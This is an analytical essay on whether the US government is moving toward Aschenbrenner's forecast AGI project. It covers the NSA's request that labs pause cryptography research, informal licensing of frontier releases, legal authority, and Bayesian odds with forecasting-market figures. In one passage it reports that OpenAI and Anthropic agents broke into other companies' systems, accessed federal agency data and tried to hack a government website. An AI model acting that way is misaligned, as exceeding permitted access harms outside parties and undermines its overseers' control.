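The president's science office had led the work on the 2025 AI Action Plan. Fifteen months later, with the choice of Clayton for the Force, an intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy. This is consistent with officials having come to regard frontier models mainly as a security problem, a change of view that Aschenbrenner's forecast requires. But the Force does not look like a headquarters for building AGI, which would need researchers, chips and a budget, and would be unlikely to start by consulting churches.

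### The NSA's request to pause research

The government's concern about hacking soon extended from finished models to research. Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics and told the government.

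In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) dates the private discussions to the summer and says that Google also reported faster progress than expected. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the New York Times (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency made the request weeks before the story appeared on December 3. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the labs agreed to pause.

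Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on December 5 but did not announce a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and expect to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027.

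Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, responded by citing the September accord as a reason for the labs to cooperate with the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as saying it was critical that they act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Two months earlier, the accord had set up private audits but given officials no authority over research.

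The request comes closer to a government AGI project than anything else officials did to the labs in 2026. They wanted one line of research to stop except in a small group, and they wanted a say in how that group continued it. One precedent should worry people who doubt the forecast. In 1940 American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on nuclear fission through a committee of scientists, and two years later the Army was running the Manhattan Project.

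In cryptography, by contrast, voluntary review did not lead to a government takeover of academic research. In 1981 a study group that the NSA had encouraged recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did, and academic cryptography still grew into a large public field. The 2026 request resembles this arrangement more than the fission precedent, because it covers a single dangerous subject and leaves the labs' main work alone. If the NSA later made similar requests about methods for training more capable models, fission would become the better comparison.

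VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If so, Fable and GPT-5.6 were only the publicly known cases. But the article gives no names, numbers or dates for the others, and a rejection could range from a firm refusal to advice a lab willingly took.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

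The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has created a de facto licensing system, in which companies wait for government approval before releasing a model although no law requires it. It says he did this by taking control of the standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do. It relies especially on the export controls, which it sees as an implicit threat against every later model.

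People with very different politics make similar criticisms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology group, treats the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof of a prediction made when Trump signed the order, that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. Transformer argues that the administration ended up with the worst kind of licensing system, one that acts after release and without consistent reasons. The comparison below between an ordinary license and the arrangement for frontier models illustrates these criticisms.

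| | Ordinary license | Review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company apply? | Yes, by law | No |
| What is the standard? | Published rules | A classified test of hacking ability |
| How long can it take? | Often a legal deadline | Up to 30 days before release to partners, then no published limit |
| What if officials object? | Written reasons and an appeal | No published procedure |
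| What if a company goes ahead anyway? | Known penalties | Unknown |

Those who read the regime as voluntary rely mainly on the order's text. The Congressional Research Service concluded in July that the order expands oversight but stops short of formal licensing or preclearance, and saw it as continuing a federal approach based largely on voluntary tests. Just Security notes that "voluntary" appears in both of the order's key provisions. It argues that Trump could not lawfully have gone further on his own, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried to require permits without support in a statute.

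This describes the law correctly, but a company deciding whether to launch a model also has to consider what officials might do to it. The argument about the courts holds only if someone sues. OpenAI waited twelve days for approval. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, it took seventeen days to get even a temporary order from a judge. A lab that expects approval within two weeks would usually lose more by suing than by waiting.

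In the summer of 2026, the federal government probably had a de facto licensing system for the largest labs and for models that are very good at hacking. The evidence is one punishment, one delay and a vague report of several refusals. It is harder to tell how the system has worked since August, or whether it includes smaller companies, because the framework is secret. If a major lab released a covered model over the government's objection and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the review is voluntary.

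### What law would support a refusal?

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release, so they would need authority under a statute. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. Its regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department could argue that letting foreigners use Mythos was such an export.

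The Harvard Law Review argues that the law fits the case poorly. A chatbot user receives only the model's answers, not the model itself, and those answers don't exist until the user asks for them. The department itself has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. Adding the models to its list of controlled items would have suited the case best, but the entry for model weights was part of a Biden administration rule that the department rescinded in May 2025 as part of Trump's deregulation.

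A weak legal theory can still be effective for a while. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so companies are left mainly with constitutional claims. Anthropic also had to decide immediately whether to keep offering a model that the department said it could not let foreigners use.

A general system of compulsory approval would face greater legal difficulties. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and control over the release of all frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The labs could also argue that publishing software is a form of speech. Courts have not settled how far that applies to AI models. When the government requires permission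 to speak, however, they normally insist on clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, none of which the 2026 arrangement publicly offers.

The Defense Production Act would not help much either, since the power to put government orders first is different from the power to stop a company from releasing a finished product. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently thought the government lacked that second power, since their bill would create it. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, provided the government discloses its reasons and courts can review them.

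The labs have begun to ask for similar controls. On November 30 Amodei suggested letting the government block both releases and training runs. He argued that the only way to make every company comply "is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with labs proving their safeguards before each further step. A lab that already waits for officials has good reason to want its rivals to have to do the same. But such a law would still give the government more control over the industry than it had in 2026.

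### From releases to research

These events changed the answers to two of the five questions that distinguish a private strategy from Aschenbrenner's Project. Officials can now delay a release, at least in practice, and the government may get a covered model before anyone else outside the lab does. Private investors still own the labs, pay for the research, and bear the cost when a product is late.

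A release review gives officials some influence over research. A company that expects officials to object to a model's hacking ability will put more work into safeguards or train a public version that is worse at hacking. The effect is limited because the threshold is secret and covers only one ability.

The review also doesn't cover the stage that matters most to Aschenbrenner, when AI systems do AI research inside a lab. The 30 days in Trump's order begin when a company plans to give a model to someone else, so a lab could keep its best model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one without offering it for review. Strict control over releases might even encourage labs to keep models in-house. Amodei's proposed waiting period would close part of the gap, but labs would still be free to choose what to build once it ended.

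Every known action by officials also slowed the labs down. Stratfor warns that restrictions on releases could hand Chinese competitors a victory. A government that believed it was in a decisive race to AGI would be reluctant to take that risk, unless it wanted to keep its companies' best work secret while it pressed ahead. The NSA's wish to let a small team continue the cryptography research is consistent with a desire for secrecy. The withdrawal of Fable and the delay of GPT-5.6 are harder to explain this way, because officials allowed GPT-5.6's public release within two weeks and Anthropic was selling a stronger Fable by the autumn.

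## The forecast's milestones compared with the record

By late 2026 officials could delay the release of a frontier model, but Aschenbrenner had forecast that they would go much further. He dated the main steps, so each can be checked separately. He expected the government project to be under way between late 2026 and the end of 2028. In the table, "not yet due" means that the event has not happened but its deadline has not passed. "Not met" would mean that a deadline had been missed, which has not happened yet for any component.

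| Component | Predicted date | State of affairs in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in Washington | 2026 or 2027 | Security officials fear what frontier models can do, but the president tells companies to press ahead | Partly met |
| Frightening demonstrations | No firm date, but early enough to cause the alarm | Models can find and exploit serious software flaws, and AI agents have broken into outside systems | Met |
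| Merger of the labs | Late 2026 to 2028 | The labs are separate companies and compete with each other | Not yet due |
| Appropriations | Late 2026 to 2028 | Congress has voted nothing close to trillions of dollars | Not yet due |
| Allied coalition | No separate date, but part of the project | The United States sells AI to allies but has no pact with them to build it | Not yet due |
| Secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Trump has ordered a plan for secure government computing, but researchers still work at their companies | Not yet due |
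| State command | Late 2026 to 2028 | Officials can hold up a release, but the labs choose their own research | Not yet due |

### Demonstrations and alarm

Mythos came close to one of Aschenbrenner's examples of a frightening demonstration, an AI that hacks into critical systems by itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes a series of accidents later in the year that also came close, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Nextgov also reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website. The attempted hack is more worrying, because the first two agencies already publish a great deal of data.

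None of those targets was a power grid or a weapons system. The component still counts as met because officials changed their behavior after Mythos and Aschenbrenner allowed for "something else entirely," though wording that broad was easy to satisfy.

Aschenbrenner also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would help set off the project. Instead, the models' abilities prompted the measures of 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach argues that China has kept up by reading published papers and reverse engineering American models, without having to steal them. If Dubach is right, securing the labs would protect less than Aschenbrenner supposed. But spies try to leave no trace, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can be very confident about this.

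Alarm is harder to judge than a hacking incident, but there is certainly more of it than in 2025. In November 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI program "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond explains in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI which automates its own research has gone from speculation to "an urgent question of national readiness". The Straits Times reported that Trump told reporters in September he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

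On the same day, though, Trump praised the companies for policing themselves, and Basu reports that he promised not to "stifle" the technology. The White House website on the subject announces a race for Super Intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." This language suggests that the government sees an opportunity, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Washington to fear AGI itself. Officials who are frightened in 2026 mostly worry that someone will misuse a model to break into computers, and few have said publicly that AGI will soon decide the balance of military power.

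Voters are more worried about AI than the president appears to be. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Such pressure makes government intervention more likely, but it would favor slowing development over a crash program to build AGI.

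Alarm can also fade without leading to government action. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. Most of those calls did not end in a state takeover, which is a reason to list alarm and command in separate rows of the table. Aschenbrenner would say that few earlier technologies frightened the security services as much as this one will.

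### The parts that are not yet due

The merger, the money, the coalition, the secure site and state command are all parts of a single project. Most of them should arrive close together if the project starts, and probably none will if it doesn't. Counting their absence as five separate failures of the forecast would therefore be a mistake.

Of the forecast's milestones, the secure site is perhaps the nearest, since Trump has at least asked for a roadmap. But Aschenbrenner also expects the site's researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a room built for secret material, and less freedom to leave. Trump's June memorandum offers security help only to willing companies, and a researcher at a frontier lab can still resign and join a rival.

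Congress could in principle appropriate the money quickly, as it did during Covid. Without an emergency, the money would have to go through the annual budget. The last fiscal year to begin before Aschenbrenner's deadline starts in October 2028, and a trillion-dollar cluster first funded then would hardly be under way by December. In practice, Congress would therefore have to appropriate the money some time before the deadline.

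Aschenbrenner wanted US allies to join a coalition to build AGI, pooling their scientists and supply chains, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction. Dubach notes that the G7 countries have issued declarations on AI and that the Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, but that neither has produced a bloc for building AGI. The White House lists exporting American chips, models and standards to allies among its main initiatives, which makes those countries customers rather than partners. Aschenbrenner also expected the United States to deny advanced technology to China. In December 2025 Trump instead announced that Nvidia could sell chips of about the H200's level to China, subject to a 25 percent charge on the revenue. A month later, the government began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would deny them.

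In directing AI labs, the US government has gone no further than making a lab wait or asking it to stop a line of work. It is not known to have ordered a lab to build anything.

### Three definitions of a government project

Whether the forecast has already come true depends on how one defines a government AGI project. A strict definition requires the government to own the labs. A middle definition requires a joint venture, or something that works like one, with the government directing its research. A loose definition requires only that national security agencies be heavily involved.

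| Definition | Closest thing in the record | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: the state owns the labs | OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake | Not yet due |
| Middle: the state directs a joint venture | The memorandums that 24 companies signed for the Genesis Mission | Not yet due |
| Loose: security agencies are heavily involved | The NSA's testing of models and its request to pause cryptography research | Met |

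Only the loose definition changes any verdict in the first table. State command changes from "not yet due" to "met", because that definition requires only government involvement. The merger, the appropriations, the coalition and the secure site are no longer required, since the NSA can examine a model without any of them. The verdicts on alarm and demonstrations stay the same under all three definitions.

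In the autumn of 2026, state ownership of the AI companies was still only a demand. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) urged the American left to seek their expropriation. OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake is far smaller. The shares would go to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Such funds normally invest for a return and leave management alone.

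Meanwhile the labs were looking for more private owners. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public described how it could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Half of each company would cost around $1.7 trillion in total at those valuations, which makes buying control close to impossible without a crash or a tax payable in shares. A crash would make the companies much cheaper, and a share tax like the one Bernie Sanders proposed would cost the Treasury nothing.

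The strict definition is useful for answering the claim that Washington has already nationalized AI. It is a poor test of Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he wrote that the project need not involve nationalization. It could also give a false positive if a government took ownership of a bankrupt lab to rescue it and had no interest in AGI.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin allows for several labs working separately under one government plan without merging. The middle definition should therefore depend more on who sets the plan than on the labs' legal structure.

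Nothing in 2026 passes that test. The Genesis memorandums bring the labs into a program for applying AI to science. The heads of the leading labs all signed the September accord, but it leaves oversight to the companies. The Super Intelligence Force gives the intelligence chief a coordinating job. According to Fortune, its members include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. His inclusion makes more sense for a group concerned with how the government uses AI than for one that builds it.

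There is ample evidence of heavy government involvement, which meets the loose definition. The NSA decides which models count as dangerous and may get them before other outsiders do. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic had placed software engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China.

### Rival readings of the forecast

The earliest of the main objections dates from July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner published. It rests on a comparison of AI with electricity and steel, which armies need but do not own. On this view, a general-purpose model is a raw input that a military user has to combine with software tools, secret data and knowledge of the mission before it has any military use. Governments are already good at keeping that last step secret, so they can let private companies run the rest of the industry, as they let civilian suppliers make most of the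 materials in a bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state supervises an unusually large part of their production.

The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov supports this reading. Anthropic delivered a model, the military ran it on classified networks, and the company kept selling other versions to everyone else. Mythos counts against it, because the model's general skills made it dangerous enough that Anthropic had to restrict it before any army had added secret data or special tools. The objector allowed for this, granting that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI turned out to be a single system that could do anything on command. In July 2024, no model like Mythos existed to test the point, and nobody could have known that a deregulating president would hold back releases.

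Another argument from 2024, the soft nationalization thesis, is that state control will grow without a change of owner. Its reasoning is that a full takeover would remove the competition that put American companies ahead, wipe out shareholders' money and lead to years of lawsuits. Officials could get nearly everything they wanted for national security by combining milder measures, and would take over a lab only as a last resort. The thesis includes thirteen groups of such measures, ranging from monitoring and resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, to approval of large training runs, limits on customers and government seats on company boards.

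The thesis fits 2026 better than the comparison with electricity does. Officials used early access to models, restrictions on foreign users, influence over who got a model first and the threat of lost contracts. They did not appoint a director or require permission for a training run. The thesis predicted that control would grow steadily, but Trump began by giving up the government's only compulsory measure, Biden's reporting rule. It also assumed that Washington would avoid holding back American AI research unless China agreed to do the same, but the best-known interventions of 2026 did hold it back. The thesis appeared before the second Trump administration began. Its evidence that Washington was already tightening control, such as the 2022 limits on chip exports to China, came from the Biden years.

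The Cairo Review made the idea more precise in June 2026 by dividing the growth of state control into stages. In the first, visibility, the state knows what the labs are training and how dangerous it is. In the second, conditional permission, officials influence who may use a model and whether the lab may release it. The third, operational integration, includes secret development work, government control over the allocation of computing capacity, priority access to chips and power, and secure facilities for selected models. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. According to the article, the United States is not close to outright nationalization, but soft nationalization is "already underway".

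By the end of 2026 the government had reached conditional permission in practice, at least for models that are good at hacking. It had not completed the first stage, since no federal law required labs to report their training runs. Operational integration had begun with the NSA's use of Mythos, but it was limited to using models. The stages therefore describe kinds of control better than they predict the order in which those kinds appear.

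They also bring the Cairo Review article closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than its calm tone suggests. A lab with secret development work, government-allocated computing and a secure site would look much like the Boeing version of his project. The main difference is that he expects a sudden move in a year or two, with the labs acting together, while the article expects private labs to come under government control gradually, usually after a specific scare.

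The article appeared after Trump's June order and the restriction on Fable, but before the events of the autumn, which are mixed evidence for its forecast. The September accord eased the pressure, or at least made self-regulation the main approach. The NSA's request about cryptography involved the government in research for the first time. The article had predicted that the confusion over Fable would lead to a formal review with clear powers, but it was followed by a framework that the public cannot read.

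Dubach is the least impressed of the four with Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. In his scorecard, which covers evidence up to May 21, 2026, he judges most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure correct or on course. For example, Aschenbrenner expected AI to master GPQA Diamond, a hard test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two of models, and it took about eighteen months. Most of the political forecasts had not come true, or events had moved in the opposite direction. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's method of extending trends works for chips and electricity because they change fairly steadily, but fails for less steady things such as coalitions and elections.

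That explanation is plausible, but the political sample is small and consists largely of events that are not yet due, as Dubach acknowledges by calling the verdict provisional. The result also depends on how the prediction is defined. Dubach writes that "full nationalisation" had not happened, which is true, but Aschenbrenner's forecast did not require it. Looking at defense contracts, Dubach concludes that a different version of the prediction did partly come true. Dubach gives less attention to the definition between this loose one and the strict one.

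Trump signed the order on frontier models twelve days after Dubach's evidence ends. Dubach had named three ways the political forecasts might still come true by 2028: the Genesis Mission could become a national project, OpenAI's data center program could move closer to state ownership, or a different administration could tighten export controls. A different administration would ordinarily not take office until January 2029, after Aschenbrenner's forecast period ends. None of the three involved control over releases, the area in which the government acted.

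### Whether the forecast can be refuted

If heavy involvement by security agencies is enough to confirm the forecast, critics can reasonably object that no plausible course of events would have proved Aschenbrenner wrong. Some of that involvement was in place almost from the start. In 2023 Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make labs report on their models, intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board the month the essay appeared. The prediction was already half true when it was published, so it deserves little credit for being true later. The word "heavily" doesn't make the prediction much easier to test, because nobody has said how much involvement would be too little.

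Aschenbrenner described contracts and joint ventures in the original essay, so his defenders can correctly reply that nobody has broadened the forecast afterward to fit the facts. He even writes that the national security state will get "very heavily involved" in one form or another, which is almost word for word the loose definition.

But the next sentence presents The Project as the only plausible response, and the rest of the passage describes a joint venture that is supposed to make AGI "functionally a project of the national security state". A defense contractor that builds a bomber follows the Pentagon's requirements, depends on its money and hands over the result, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI design models for the general market and supply the government with a version. The essay's own examples therefore support the middle definition, not one that counts any contract or safety test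 as success.

Situational Awareness also notes, in a footnote, that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and says this should not happen again. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the key officials. This makes the middle definition easier to check, because a project with confirmed leaders, trillions of dollars from Congress and a cluster large enough to see from space could keep its research secret but not its existence. A smaller project would be harder to detect if officials directed a lab's research by private agreement and paid for it from a classified budget. It would still satisfy the middle definition, so the forecast could come true with little evidence for outsiders to find.

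Aschenbrenner's forecast can also be defended as a claim that the government will take over whenever AGI comes, which no date can refute. He treats the government's arrival as certain and its timing as open, and allows that officials may not understand what is happening until an intelligence explosion has already begun. His dated forecast is separate and can fail at the end of 2028. If it fails because AGI has not arrived, he may have been wrong about the technology more than about Washington. The failure would damage his argument much more if the labs had built AGI by then, officials knew it, and company executives were still deciding what to do with it.

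## How far the record lowers the odds of a government project by 2028

Aschenbrenner's forecast cannot be proven wrong until the end of 2028, but the US government's actions since June 2024 can already make it more or less likely. The size of the change depends on how likely a government project seemed to begin with and how differently officials would have acted if they were heading toward one. Bayes's rule combines those two judgments into an updated probability. The inputs below are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with and recalculate.

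### Bayes's rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it will not, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67. New evidence changes the odds by a simple multiplication:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability of the claim is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

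A president may well deregulate AI whether or not they later take charge of the labs. Deregulation is therefore evidence against a government project only to the extent that presidents who never take charge are more likely to deregulate than those who eventually do.

Suppose that in mid-2024 someone thought there was a 40% chance that the US government would start an AGI project by the end of 2028. A government project here means one whose research the government directs, regardless of who owns the labs.

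### No project by the end of 2026

Nobody has reported a government AGI project so far. How much that matters depends on when one would have been likely to start.

Suppose that a government project starting by the end of 2028 had only a 10% chance of starting by the end of 2026. The chance of seeing no project by the end of 2026 was then 90% if one is coming by the end of 2028, and 100% if not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers the odds of a project from 0.67 to 0.6 and the probability from 40% to 37.5%.

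If the start was instead equally likely at any time from mid-2024 to the end of 2028, a project starting in that period had a four-in-nine chance of not having begun yet, since two of the four and a half years remain. The ratio is then 0.44, and the probability falls to about 23%.

The two answers differ only because they assume different timing. The first assumption is much closer to Situational Awareness, because the period in which it places the project has only just begun. An even spread over time would suit someone who thought the government might take over the labs at any moment, regardless of how capable the technology was. The ratio moves slightly closer to 1 because a small secret project could have begun without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

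### The policies of 2025

The next piece of evidence is the private-led strategy of deregulation, Stargate and the campaign against state AI laws. If Washington would have adopted this strategy in 50% of the futures with a government project and 80% of those without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625, and the probability falls from 37.5% to about 27%.

A ratio below 1 is reasonable. Aschenbrenner expected the project under any administration, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that his argument had not assumed Trump's commercial and deregulatory turn. A president who likes private industry and sells access to American chips is less likely than the average president to found a state project. But there are good reasons to think that a ratio of 0.625 gives the 2025 policies too much weight.

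Deregulation, Stargate and preemption are not independent evidence, because all three come from one administration with one view of the industry. Applying a likelihood ratio of 0.625 to each would wrongly lower the probability from 37.5% to about 13%. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule because he wanted the labs to move faster, so it is no surprise that he also welcomed private data centers and opposed state regulation. Each further policy of this kind adds little evidence. Stargate is a partial exception because investors had to risk their own money, but Aschenbrenner had predicted enormous private spending before any state project.

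Because all three policies depend on Trump, they could change together if he changed his mind about who should build AGI. He is due to stay in office until January 20, 2029, three weeks after the forecast's deadline, so his preferences matter far more to this forecast than a longer record of other presidents would.

The record is also weaker evidence against a government project because Aschenbrenner predicts a long period of official neglect before a sudden turn, as with Covid and the early uranium committee. An observer in the summer of 1941 could have cited almost two years of neglect as evidence against an American bomb project that was only months away. If people who believe the forecast and people who doubt it both expected Washington to do little in 2025, its inaction that year doesn't support either view over the other.

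This defense means that the government's inaction is not evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's forecast. People also remember the neglected dangers that suddenly prompted a national effort and forget the many warnings that officials ignored and never had to act on. The history of the atomic bomb shows that such a sudden turn is possible, but not how often one happens.

The most important limit on this evidence is that the officials who made policy in 2025 mostly did not believe AGI was close and decisive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that officials come to believe this and a 50% chance that they then start a project. If they would never start one otherwise, the chance of a project is 40%. The 2025 policies may be reason to think the same officials would be a little more reluctant even after a shock convinced them, which would lower the 50% to 45%. But the total would then fall only to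 36%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.85 instead of 0.625.

The ratio should stay below 1 because the 2025 strategy has created private debts and long contracts that would make a takeover more expensive, whatever officials believe by then. It has also given investors a reason to lobby against one. A ratio of 0.85 allows for this and lowers the probability from 37.5% to about 34%.

### The alarm of 2026

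By late 2026, some officials were frightened of what the models could do, so their actions then test the forecast better than anything they did in 2025. They responded with reviews before release and a voluntary accord, and did not ask Congress for a project to build AGI.

People disagree about whether these controls are evidence for or against a government project. If officials were twice as likely to impose them in futures that lead to a project as in futures that don't, the ratio is 2. If they were half as likely, it is 0.5. The table applies each ratio separately to the 27% above.

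| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | | 0.67 | 40% |
| No project by the end of 2026 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| The policies of 2025 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The controls of 2026, if they lead toward a project | 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The controls of 2026, if they replace a project | 0.5 | 0.19 | 16% |

A ratio of 2 puts the answer slightly above the starting point, while 0.5 puts it at less than half the starting point. Which ratio is better depends mostly on what "project" means. If it means state ownership of the labs, 0.5 is better, because a government that can examine a model, delay it and influence who gets it first has much of what it would want from ownership without buying the shares. 0.5 is also better if "project" means a merged laboratory at a secret site, because officials who are satisfied with reviewing the companies'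 models have less reason to gather the researchers in one place.

If private labs under growing government direction can count as a project, a ratio of 2 is easier to defend, because officials would build such a project partly from the controls. If heavy involvement by security agencies is enough, there is no need to calculate the odds, because the event has already happened.

The best argument against seeing the controls as a substitute for a government project is that they may be first steps toward one. Governments rarely start a large program in its final form. They appoint a committee, ask for information, discover that they lack the power to act on it, and then seek that power. Carter reported that the Super Intelligence Force was launched in October 2026, and it could develop this way. Roosevelt's uranium committee first met in October 1939, about 26 months before the full-scale bomb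 effort began. If the Force led to a project at the same pace, the project would begin in December 2028, just inside the deadline.

One precedent is a poor basis for predicting a date, but it shows that a project can soon follow a weak committee. However, officials who had decided against a project would probably have behaved in much the same way. They would still need to know what new models could do, and they would still appoint someone to coordinate the agencies. The odds rise much only if officials take a step they would be unlikely to take otherwise, such as asking Congress to pay for a government training cluster or telling a lab what to build next.

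The government's alarm raises the odds of a project, while its response lowers them, so it helps to assess the two separately. Aschenbrenner's forecast included a frightened government by 2026, which would have been more surprising to someone who expected AI to remain an ordinary industry. If such alarm was 70% likely in futures with a project and 40% likely in the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.75. If alarmed officials would have chosen vetting and accords 60% of the time on the way to a project and 95% of the time otherwise, the ratio for the response is about 0.63, which is roughly the value that overstated the evidence from all the policies of 2025.

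The ratios for the alarm and the response multiply to about 1.1, so the two nearly cancel out. The whole record modestly lowers a 40% chance, to 36% with the weaker ratio for 2025 or 29% with the stronger one. Someone who started at 80% would end between 71% and 77%.

The response would lower the odds much more if officials had been frightened of AGI itself. Most were afraid of hacking, and testing models before release is a sensible remedy for that. Trump did sign an accord about "super intelligence", but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the term there just means AI, so his signature doesn't show that he thinks machines will soon surpass people. According to Basu, he does expect AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but a president can evidently believe that and still leave the companies in charge. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the president holding a more specific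 belief, that whoever has the best AI will win a war.

### Published forecasts

Several forecasting sites have put odds on related events, though none of the questions quite matches Aschenbrenner's project. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a similar question with a later deadline, and PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI have recorded its terms and prices. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers any leading lab, while *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* covers one company up to the end of 2027. An older Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, has no fixed deadline.

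| Platform | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Before 2029, will the government "take control of any US AI company or project"? | 20% in November 2025, 23% in early June 2026 |
| Kalshi | Yes if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before January 1, 2030 | 37% on March 18, 2026, 40% in early June 2026 |
| Manifold | Yes if, before 2029, the government "assumes ownership or control of a major artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory" | 23% in September 2025 |
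| Manifold | "Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?" | 14% in April 2026 |
| Metaculus | Will the group that develops the first AGI "be part of a nationalized organization"? | 12% in December 2024 |

The Kalshi price looks much higher than the others, partly because its question covers an extra year. If the chance of a takeover is the same in every month, 40% by the end of 2029 implies about 31% by the end of 2028. Most of the remaining gap may be noise. According to Octagon AI, people had traded only 419 contracts. It also reports that the price fell nine points in April and recovered two days later, both for no known reason. The two Manifold markets are even smaller.

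All these questions except the one about the first AGI are about control of a company or lab, which a government can take without trying to build AGI. Taking over a bankrupt lab to protect its customers would count. Directing several labs through ordinary defense contracts might not, though it could fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. The exact wording of a question can also affect the result. The Manifold question about Anthropic counts the power to override the company's leaders on the "deployment of AI models", and two months after the 14% price the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the market. Another question on the site, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, has "soft" and "hard" nationalization judged separately to try to avoid disputes over what counts.

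The change in the Metaculus figure is more informative than its level. A rise from 20% to 23% implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for everything that happened between November 2025 and early June 2026, including the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic and the announcement of Mythos. Users apparently thought these events slightly outweighed seven months without a takeover, although some of the change may come from different people making predictions. The June figures predate the withdrawal of Fable, the September accord and the NSA's request to pause cryptography research.

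The 23% estimate already accounts for the policies of 2025, so lowering it for deregulation and Stargate would count them twice.

The most careful estimate comes from a workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy about AIR-10, their name for an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They consider it close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. Participants were asked to assume that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035, and to estimate how likely it was to be "built and acquired via a USG-led project", meaning one led by the US government.

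The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave ranges for what an ideally informed forecaster would say, and these averaged 11% to 61%. The workshop took place before the events of 2026.

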